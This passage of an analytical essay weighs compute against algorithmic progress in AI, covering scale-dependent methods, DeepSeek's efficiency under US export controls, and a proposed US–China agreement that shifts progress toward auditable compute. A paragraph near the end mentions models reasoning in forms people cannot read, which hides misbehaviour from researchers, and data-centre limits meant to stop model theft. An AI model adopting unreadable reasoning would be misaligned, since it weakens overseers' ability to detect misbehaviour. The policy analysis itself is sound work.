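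Researchers could plausibly have found both the Transformer and Chinchilla with modest compute. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the Transformer would still have been a major improvement, but Chinchilla would have had almost no benefit. This is consistent with Barnett's catalogue, in which most innovations took little compute to discover, because the catalogue doesn't measure how much each one helped at a given scale.

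Some methods might be harder to recognise as useful than the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. Researchers limited to small models would have good reason to discard such algorithms.

### The Chicago tests

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago, divided well-known methods into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones. Among the compute-dependent methods, it estimated from published results that the Transformer gave gains of 20× to 50× and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, gave 7× to 11×. The compute-independent methods gave gains of 1.7× or less, though one of them, FlashAttention, also made training two to four times faster by moving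 less data around the chip.

They then tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2, running each for 50,000 steps. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given error rate by the number the altered model needed.

| Method | Group | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which shares parts of the attention calculation | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
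| Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some earlier ones | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation, which steadies signals inside the network | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent methods together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

As the team expected, the two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and did little harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, mentions the 3.5× gain but not the lower one in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* If the gain from such methods shrinks as models grow, they would be more useful to a developer under a low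 compute cap than to one at the frontier.

Some of the results are also hard to interpret. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower error than both the standard model and layer normalisation. By the team's definition, its gain should be at least 1, but the reported figure is 0.96. Multi-query attention has a similar but smaller discrepancy. These methods' true gains in the larger model may be higher than reported, which would strengthen the case that they depend on scale, but the published numbers don't show whether they are.

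The team omitted the most important comparisons. It did not test the Transformer against an LSTM, and it left out mixture-of-experts models because they were impractical at this size. Results at two sizes that differ by a factor of about two are also weak evidence about runs a million times larger. The experiments covered only the first twelfth of full training, which would have taken about 600,000 steps.

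Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gains. On the logarithmic scale that the MIT team uses, the estimates from published results put the share at 86 to 89 per cent, close to the MIT figure. This only partly confirms the MIT figure, because the Transformer accounts for much of the total in both cases.

Davidson had argued that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use a few hundred H100s. That is tiny next to a final training run, but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and probably large enough to reveal many scale-dependent methods. This is a good reason to expect trouble after a deep cut in compute, but a weaker one after a freeze, since laboratories would still have those few hundred H100s.

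### Mixture-of-experts, data and reinforcement learning

The MIT estimates treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain, based on other people's papers. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with scale, reaching 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. In the online discussion of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a reader cites a third study, which he takes to show a 3× gain when the model uses one in 8 of its experts for each word and 6× when it uses one in 32. He suspects that other comparisons find smaller gains because they train mixture-of-experts models on the same amount of text as standard models, although mixture-of-experts models need much more to perform at their best.

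The studies disagree too much to give a reliable number for the gain from mixture-of-experts. But the assumed 2× is the largest scale-independent gain in the MIT estimates, so if it grows with scale, very little of the counted progress would be independent of compute. The basic idea of mixture-of-experts dates from 1991, but developers got the largest benefits decades later, once they could spread a model's many experts over large clusters. This suggests that they had lacked hardware and engineering more than ideas.

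Better data might matter more than any of these designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that data quality accounts for most software progress. The MIT team ran no experiments on data and left data out of its totals. It cites a comparison in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, and the creators of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

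Adding a 3× gain from data and a 1.7× gain from better ways of splitting text into pieces would shorten Forethought's doubling times to about 6 months with growing compute and 10 months at a fixed scale, narrowing the gap between them a little. This assumes that both gains are the same at every scale, and for data the evidence is mixed. Forethought cites a study in which removing poor text helped small runs but helped less as compute grew, until it was best to keep everything. Another study, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that a good enough method of choosing data could make models improve much faster with scale.

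Research on choosing data is probably one of the better uses for extra staff when compute is scarce. If its benefits shrink in large runs, laboratories under a compute cap have a strong reason to invest in it, but laboratories that expect to keep growing have little reason to.

Reinforcement learning may depend on scale in another way. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward successful attempts. Forethought points out that a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

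Nobody has measured how this gain varies with scale. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long training process, so an experiment would have to control for everything that came before. The greatest benefit of reinforcement learning may also be better performance on unfamiliar problems, and there is no agreed way to measure that. If the method needs capable models, a freeze at 10^18 FLOP would probably have ruled it out, but a freeze today would not, because laboratories already have large enough models.

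### Slower or faster research at constant compute

Forethought sets out an argument that scale dependence might make research at constant compute less promising. If algorithms would have taken 13 months to double in efficiency without growing compute, rather than the 8 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, then forecasts of algorithmic progress at constant compute should be lower.

The pace of algorithmic progress affects how well a cap on training runs would work. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 could do the work of 16 after 2.5 years. At a doubling every 13 months, it would take more than four years. Forethought concludes that there would be less need to ban algorithm research alongside a cap. But the historical rate is a poor guide to any period of a few years, because at 10^18 FLOP one invention supplied most of the gain.

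The same evidence can also raise expectations for future algorithmic progress. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible improvements. Researchers working at 10^27 FLOP can find methods that were useless at 10^18, and a future laboratory working at 10^32 might find many more. We can infer little from the number of good methods in one pool about the number in the next. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* similarly asks what might happen after a third change as large as the first two.

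Another reader replies that neither change made much difference when it was introduced, and that both became important as spending on compute grew. Without that growth, he expects an "intelligence damp squib". His claim about their early effect fits Chinchilla better than the Transformer, which cut compute more than 20-fold in its first published tests.

Forethought's optimistic case has little direct evidence. One of its arguments is that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. That may suggest that larger systems will have new abilities, but it doesn't show how many useful algorithms researchers would find at a given scale, or how quickly.

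The pessimistic argument is strongest when compute stays at a level that researchers have already explored for years, and the optimistic one is strongest just after a large expansion, when almost none of the newly possible ideas have been tried. A freeze on compute that began today would follow a large expansion, so progress might hold up well for a few years while researchers worked through what the latest chips had made possible, then slow as they ran out of good ideas at that scale.

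With more researchers, a laboratory could search a pool of ideas faster, but large discoveries would still be rare. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of two every eight years, as the Transformer and Chinchilla did, the chance of at least one in any four years is 63 per cent. Doubling research labour would increase research effort by 26 per cent, which would raise that chance to 72 per cent if discoveries come in proportion to effort. Two discoveries are far too few to establish the rate, but if it is roughly right, a laboratory could double its research staff for four years and still make no large discovery.

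## DeepSeek under export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while American laboratories have bought as many as they could afford. The controls are therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether a shortage of compute pushes companies into algorithm research. If it does, Chinese laboratories should have shifted toward that research. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model, released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models and was unusually cheap to train.

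### What the controls restricted

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. For example, a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second would score 4,800. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

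Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes these as basically the same chips with slower links. The H800 was also slower at very precise arithmetic, which matters little for AI, but it was as fast as an H100 for the calculations used in training.

The table combines their account with dates from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) and The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

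| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia discloses that it may no longer sell the A100 and H100 to China |
| October 2022 | The first general rule takes effect, and Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | A stricter rule bans the A800 and H800 as well |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The government announces a worldwide framework, then rescinds it in May before its main obligations take effect |
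| April 2025 | Nvidia announces restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip made for export |
| Later in 2025 | Beijing blocks imports of the H20 |
| December 2025 | The US agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee, but none has reached China by late April 2026 |

The gap in chip quality was much wider by 2025 than when DeepSeek bought its H800s. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20 and 5.2 times the performance per dollar. With the H200, the performance gap would shrink to 3.5-fold.

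Chinese companies could also get around the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* mentions a black market in restricted chips and the use of computers in other countries. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents evidence that Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, was using restricted chips. Outsiders therefore don't know how much compute any Chinese laboratory lost, so it is hard to measure how strongly the laboratories responded to the loss.

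### How DeepSeek saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Most of them sit in small networks called experts. V3 routes each token, which is a word or part of a word, to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that handles every token, so it uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Training computation is roughly proportional to the parameters in use, so training V3 took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but V3 could store far more.

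Mixture-of-experts models waste time if they send too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips holding the others have to wait. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a score adjustment that falls when the expert receives too many tokens and rises when it receives too few. The adjustment affects which experts the model picks but not how heavily it weights their outputs.

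DeepSeek's second method, latent attention, saves memory. A Transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. V3 stores one short list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this reduces the stored data by up to 93.3 per cent. The saving mainly helps when people use the model, because each chip can handle more or longer conversations. It does little to reduce the computation in a final training run, though it could make reinforcement learning cheaper, because that stage requires a model to generate many answers.

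DeepSeek also did most of V3's large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16-bit numbers. But 8-bit numbers cover a small range, so one very large value can make the chip round many others badly. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups so that a large value affects the rounding only in its own group. It also computed long sums in a more precise part of the chip and kept sensitive components at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

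The work most often linked to the export controls concerns communication between chips. V3's experts were spread across many machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek overlapped the two and sent each token to at most four machines. But the H800's handicap was in the links within a machine, which ran at 160 gigabytes a second, and the links between machines were slower still, at 50. So a laboratory with H100s would probably have faced much the same problem with this design.

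### An elevenfold difference in chip-hours

V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800 hours. Josephson compares this with about 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with similar performance.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |

Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller number of active parameters explains nearly all of the difference. Each chip must have done about the same amount of computation per hour in both runs. The 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling seem to have made up for slower links and an awkward design, but saved little beyond that.

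At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run cost $5.6 million, which DeepSeek says excludes earlier research and trial runs. If final runs took the same share of its research compute as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, 12 to 23 per cent, the total including experiments would be $24 million to $46 million. The experiments matter more than the final run for judging how productive DeepSeek's research was, but nobody outside the company knows how many it ran.

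The comparison with Llama also favors DeepSeek. Meta released Llama five months earlier and chose a design that uses every parameter for every token, although mixture-of-experts models were already well known.

In an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued past innovations) argued that V3's efficiency was not "highly unusual". He compared it with the usual estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, however, an elevenfold saving would take 2.2 years, and DeepSeek had only five months. Taken at face value, the comparison puts DeepSeek almost two years ahead of the trend.

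DeepSeek's share of that lead depends on how much of it came from mixture-of-experts. The University of Chicago team put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7× to 11×. At 7×, a factor of 1.6 remains, or about five months of progress at the trend rate. But the MIT team assumed a gain of only 2×, which would leave a factor of 5.5 and put DeepSeek more than a year ahead.

V3 would be better compared with two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as both, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute its model used. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, mostly around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. If he is right, V3 may have been close to what leading laboratories could already do in private,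 though it was certainly well ahead of Meta.

### Whether scarcity caused the innovation

Brookings describes an unintended effect of the export controls: "Scarcity fosters innovation." DeepSeek developed efficient methods while chips were hard to get, but that alone doesn't show that it would have developed fewer of them with more chips. The company was founded in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no record from before them to compare.

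DeepSeek's skills may predate the chip shortage. In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund from which it grew. High-Flyer had already worked on machine learning and on using its computers more efficiently. Allen sees some truth in the claim that the controls failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejects the conclusion that companies can do without large numbers of advanced chips.

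Companies with plenty of chips also want to use them efficiently. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent could run its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which were legal at the time, with software and modelling techniques that use weaker hardware efficiently. They see this as an example of efficiency gains across machine learning. Those gains would probably have reached China without any controls.

Most of the DeepSeek-V3 innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from research done outside DeepSeek. The V3 technical report credits outside work for the basic ideas behind predicting several tokens at once, low-precision training and parts of the communication schedule. Much of that research came from companies with far more compute. A laboratory in one country can use discoveries made elsewhere, but a worldwide cap would leave every laboratory short of compute, with fewer discoveries to borrow. The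 whole industry could therefore probably achieve less by substituting algorithms for compute than DeepSeek's success suggests.

The controls also had not deprived DeepSeek of the chips it needed for V3. The final run used 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, the company has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether any were subject to export bans. More chips might have let DeepSeek run more experiments or train a larger model, but V3 is evidence of what it could do with fast chips bought before the rules tightened.

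Some of V3's ability may also have come from other models. DeepSeek used one of its own R1 reasoning models to help train V3, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training appear to leave out the compute used to develop that model. In April 2026, the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, but it could have done so accidentally, since text on the internet includes a lot of chatbot output. If V3 did learn from rivals' models, part of the compute behind its performance was used by those rivals and isn't counted in DeepSeek's total. There is no public estimate of how much.

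### Evidence from papers and patents

DeepSeek's case alone cannot show what would have happened without the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and American AI research from 2022 to 2025. It searches the titles and abstracts of papers for terms linked to scarce computing resources, such as model compression and efficient training. After October 2022, Chinese output rose relative to American output in several of these areas, including compression, more efficient fine-tuning and running models on small devices.

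This fits the substitution story, but the method has a serious weakness. The comparison uses the number of contributions and not their share of each country's AI research. Chinese output would therefore also have risen if Chinese AI research had simply grown faster in every area, and Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI publications did grow sharply relative to American ones. The data also cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to establish an earlier trend. (The figure caption gives a baseline in 2020, but the methods section gives the third quarter of 2022, which is the only one of the two that fits the data.)

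Jin and colleagues also studied how often developers copied code repositories for language models in the weeks around four US policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository during hours associated with China and by 0.012 during hours associated with the United States. Time of day only roughly indicates nationality, and copying a repository shows interest in open models, which is different from discovering better algorithms. The researchers describe the results as associations and don't claim that the controls caused the increases.

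An older policy provides stronger causal evidence. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had dropped 18 products from the draft list, which created a comparison group. Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent, relative to firms that had imported the dropped ones. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled patent applications for technologies related to the restricted goods.

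So export controls can push firms into research. However, the study measures spending and patents, not whether the firms' technology ended up as good as it would have been without the controls. Sanctions also don't always have this effect. Chinese companies on the US Entity List, which restricts sales to named firms, seem to have produced fewer and lower-quality patents after the US listed them.

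The Cobb-Douglas function gives a rough estimate of how much a response like that of 2007 would help in AI. Suppose a laboratory employs 49 per cent more research labour but has to buy H20s, which provide about a fifth of the processing performance of Nvidia's best chips for the same money.

| Labour exponent | Effect of 49% more labour | Effect of a 5.2-fold loss of compute | Research effort afterwards |
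|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | +14% | −67% | 38% of the original |
| 0.67 | +31% | −42% | 76% of the original |

Research effort falls in both cases. The calculation overstates the loss for a laboratory that already owns good chips or can rent them abroad, as many Chinese laboratories could. But it shows how controls could move spending towards research and still slow algorithmic progress.

### From V3 to Huawei's chips

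DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further ways to make attention more efficient. Both merge the stored data for groups of neighbouring tokens, but one merges much larger groups. The method with smaller groups also uses only a selection of the merged entries for each new token. Together, the two methods make it practical to process a million tokens at once.

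Like V3's latent attention, this design yields most of its savings when the model reads or writes long texts. Many analysts expect the controls to hurt Chinese laboratories when they run models for users. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the restrictions have not stopped these laboratories from producing competitive models but may make it harder to offer them to large numbers of users. Such a company has good reason to look for ways to run models more efficiently, and those methods may do little to reduce the compute needed for training.

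DeepSeek has acknowledged that it is short of chips. When it released V4, it said the price of the larger version could fall considerably in the second half of 2026, once Huawei shipped large numbers of systems built on its Ascend 950 chips, and that it expected supply to remain tight until then. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

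Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Huawei says its chips did some of V4's training, but *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, which is much more complex than running a finished model. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make Huawei's chips the core hardware for training the next model.

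Moving to Huawei also takes staff time. At the end of September, DeepSeek released versions of six of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. This helps the company get more compute, but engineers doing this work are not looking for algorithms that need less computation. A shortage of one supplier's chips may push a laboratory towards other chips as well as towards algorithm research.

Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier on public tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Jin and colleagues cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the gap between open and closed models narrowed from 8 to 1.7 per cent on some benchmarks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so people often use such estimates to measure how close China is to the frontier.

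The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the gap between Chinese and American ones. Some open models come from other countries, and some Chinese models are closed. American companies may have better models that they haven't released, and a developer can do well on public benchmarks without matching a rival on less familiar tasks. Comparing algorithms also requires knowing how much compute each side used, not just how many months one trails the other. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, it grows 2.4-fold in four months. A laboratory that trails by four months with a tenth of the leader's training compute must therefore have methods about four times as efficient, or have learned from the leader's models. If it has two fifths of the leader's compute, its methods are about as efficient as the leader's.

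The shortage could also get worse. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It projected that a single frontier model would need millions by 2030 if growth continued. Most evidence from the first few years of export controls may therefore come from a time when the controls did not yet limit the largest runs.

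### Where the savings go

After DeepSeek's success, some commentators predicted that more efficient methods would reduce demand for AI chips. If so, laboratories could spend the savings on further research. Matthew Barnett argued in an Epoch AI essay that better algorithms would instead increase spending on compute.

Barnett starts from the idea that better algorithms make AI cheaper. Whether people then spend more or less on AI depends on how easily it can replace other goods and services. If it replaces them easily, the lower price draws so many new uses that total spending rises. If not, people get the same benefits for less money. Barnett gives two reasons to expect higher spending. Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile because they produce more capable models, and cheaper AI can take over more work that people now do. He expects DeepSeek-V3's main methods to keep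 improving results at the largest scales, so they should encourage companies to train bigger models.

Barnett draws his evidence from AI itself rather than from the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource sometimes increases its consumption. He notes that most studies of modern energy markets find the opposite. In AI, compute spending rose more than a thousandfold during a decade of rapid algorithmic progress. This disproves the claim that efficiency always lowers spending, but it cannot show that efficiency caused the rise. Investors may have spent more because chips improved or because they expected large profits.

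His essay also contains the best counter-argument. Spending on computing grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of US economic output in 2000 as prices fell sharply. After the dot-com crash its share fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and Barnett estimates that spending on computing hardware is now about 0.6 per cent of output. One explanation is that most people had the computers they wanted. The same could happen with AI if chatbots remain its main product. Barnett thinks AI will be different because it could replace human labour, which receives about 60 per cent of US output. Spending on computing hardware would have to grow a hundredfold to match that.

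Spending since then has followed his prediction, with OpenAI roughly tripling its compute budget in 2026. The release of V4 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Within days, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were asking Huawei for more chips, according to The Standard, although this was partly because V4 was suited to those chips. Saturation could still come later, as it did after four decades in Barnett's historical example.

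If he is right, a lab that discovers a more efficient method will usually use it to train a better model instead of moving the freed chips to research. Research would gain little from those chips anyway if final runs take as small a share of research compute as they did at OpenAI. Researchers would benefit more if the new method also reduced the compute their experiments need.

DeepSeek doesn't treat efficiency as a replacement for scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a cheaper model, released in September, as a starting point for "continued scaling efforts" and says DeepSeek will scale up pre-training and post-training together with the design of the model.

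## A plan to move effort from algorithms to compute

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed moving effort from algorithm research to compute. The scenario describes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

According to Forethought, the largest training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. This millionfold increase over nine years is about 4.6-fold a year, roughly the rate at which training compute has grown since 2010. But governments would slow algorithmic progress by holding back algorithm research, so that compute supplied most of the improvement in AI.

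The agreement would also cap how capable AI systems could be. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would raise the cap together from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted people. Better algorithms would not let companies exceed the cap, so slowing algorithmic progress matters mainly for limiting what people could do in secret or after the agreement collapsed.

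### Why the forecasters prefer compute

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and a few factories make them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory and trace most of the older ones through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The two countries would move the chips to licensed data centres that both could audit. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the new data centres, and nobody could train models of that size until someone had rebuilt them.

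Nobody can take back an algorithm in this way. A researcher can remember the idea behind a new method and explain it to someone else, and a secret project can then use it without building anything.

The table shows what would remain if the agreement collapsed in 2035 and the largest training runs fell back to 10^26 FLOP. The yearly gains are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every method works equally well at all scales. The forecasters expect some algorithmic progress under the plan, partly because AI safety research would probably produce some as a side effect.

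| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over nine years | Share of progress due to compute | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^26 FLOP run in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 billion× | 40% | 10^35 FLOP |
| 4.6× | 1 million× | 50% | 10^32 FLOP |
| 3× | 20,000× | 58% | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 1.7× (half the threefold pace) | 140× | 74% | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the usual estimate, compute would already supply most of the progress, so that goal alone would not require slowing algorithm research. But the forecasters expect AI systems to speed up this research greatly if nobody intervenes. Even starting from threefold a year, halving the pace would reduce the algorithmic gain that survives a collapse from 20,000-fold to 140-fold.

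Slower algorithmic progress would also hold back anyone using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed. The forecasters think a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. They put the chance that such a project would overtake top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. They are more worried that the agreement itself will dissolve or weaken badly by then, which they think has about a 50 per cent chance of happening.

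Alexander expects that chips and algorithms will eventually improve enough for a university to train a dangerous model. He thinks some cheap measures could delay this, but stopping it entirely might require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. The main plan therefore doesn't include a general research ban like MIRI's and is meant to finish the most important safety work within a decade or two.

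### How compulsory publication could slow research

Regulators would do the most to slow algorithm research, and compulsory publication would slow it further. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency."

Companies would do their research in special data centres that recorded everything that happened inside. The public could ask to see the code, the instructions that researchers gave to AI systems and the results of experiments. The finished models and some of the training data would stay secret. To make it hard to smuggle out a model, the data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. Everything sent out would go into a public database. Outsiders could also buy compute in these data centres and run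 experiments on the same terms as company researchers.

The forecasters believe that a company's main protection against its rivals is knowing better methods. If rivals could copy a method at once, a company would profit less from paying researchers to find it. Chips would still be worth buying, because a company doesn't have to share them.

They give the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers want to keep reasoning readable because it helps them notice when a model is misbehaving. But each company has a reason to look for a more powerful, unreadable alternative in case a competitor finds one first. If publication were compulsory, a company could see that nobody else was seriously trying, and it would gain no lasting lead by trying itself.

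Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that spread slowly. These include large collections of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, and scale-dependent methods, which are of little use without a lot of compute.

### Whether it would slow research

Patents address a similar problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publication. Under Plan A, competitors could use a discovery immediately. That would weaken the incentive to make discoveries, but it would let every laboratory build on the others' results and skip experiments they have already run.

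Suppose five equal laboratories keep all their methods secret. If they start publishing everything and divide the work without overlap, each can draw on five times as much research. They could then cut their research effort by 80 per cent, and algorithms would improve as fast as they did under secrecy. Real laboratories already learn from one another, through papers and through staff who change jobs. If each already learns half of what the others discover, they could cut effort by only 40 per cent without slowing progress.

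Companies might not cut research that much. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so a method that did the same work with 10 per cent less compute would save the company $5 billion a year, even if every rival had the method too. Competition might force it to pass some of the saving on to customers, and each company would prefer somebody else to pay for the research. But compute budgets would keep growing under Plan A, and the reward for using compute more efficiently would grow with them.

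In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that the plan neglects the advantage of being first to use a discovery. Another commenter said a podcast host had suggested that publication might attract researchers more than secrecy does, as it had at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. According to the commenter, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this compelling and agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" would have to come from regulation.

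It is unclear from the history of AI how much publication matters. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all built their models on it. But leading companies have become more secretive, and there is little sign that algorithmic progress has slowed. Research budgets grew enormously over the same period, which could have offset any slowdown caused by secrecy.

Publication also helps secret projects directly. The forecasters very roughly guess that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach such projects if companies published nearly everything, and 47 per cent if researchers worked inside secure sites and auditors released edited reports. Publication would have to slow algorithmic progress by about 30 per cent, on top of any slowing from regulation, to leave secret projects no better off than they would be with secure sites and edited reports.

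The strictest arrangement, in which researchers and auditors could not leave the sites, would let only about 14 per cent through. Publication would then have to slow progress by 79 per cent to break even. But the forecasters think it would be extremely difficult to keep algorithms from foreign intelligence services. They also want publication mainly because they expect governments to regulate AI better if outside experts can check what companies tell them, and because they think openness would make it harder for anyone to abuse control over AI.

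### More compute makes algorithms easier to find

Training compute and algorithms may be hard to separate as the plan requires. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms would improve about 4.3-fold a year in the long run if compute grew 4.6-fold a year and experiments kept a constant share of it.

In that model, regulators would have to limit the growth of experiment compute to about 1.8-fold a year to hold algorithmic progress to 1.7-fold a year. By 2035, experiment compute would have grown about 180-fold and training compute a millionfold. If experiments started with the 90 per cent share of compute that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, their share would fall to less than 0.2 per cent. Auditors inside the data centres could try to enforce the limit, but companies would have a strong case for more experiments, because they would not want to risk a 10^32 FLOP training run on poorly tested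 methods.

Even that small share would amount to about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, or more than a thousand of today's largest training runs. Progress in the model is slow despite this compute because of the assumption that improvements keep getting harder to find. If larger experiments reveal kinds of improvement that nobody could detect before, progress could be much faster.

Forethought thinks they would, since even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in a large enough run. Chinchilla fits this pattern, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers corrected the earlier rule soon after training runs became large enough for the correction to matter. The essay also says that finding the mistake required a series of very large, expensive training runs. That gives regulators some hope, because auditors would notice these runs and could refuse to allow them.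 They would find it much harder to spot a good idea in a small experiment.

Delaying a discovery could also make its eventual effect more sudden. In Forethought's example, a method would cut the compute needed threefold if researchers found it today, but a hundredfold if they found it later, when runs are larger. At the plan's rate of compute growth, a hundredfold saving is worth three years of progress. If the method's advantage grew as steeply with compute as the Transformer's did in the MIT experiments, the saving would rise from 3× at 10^26 FLOP to about 300× at 10^32, although nobody knows whether such a trend would hold that far.

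A jump like that would be hard for regulators to manage under a capability ceiling. But scale-dependent methods also have an advantage for the plan, since they would lose much of their benefit if the data centres were gone. The method in the example would again save only a factor of three at 10^26 FLOP. So scale dependence makes algorithmic progress harder to slow while compute grows, but easier to reverse.

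### An efficient algorithm from a small group

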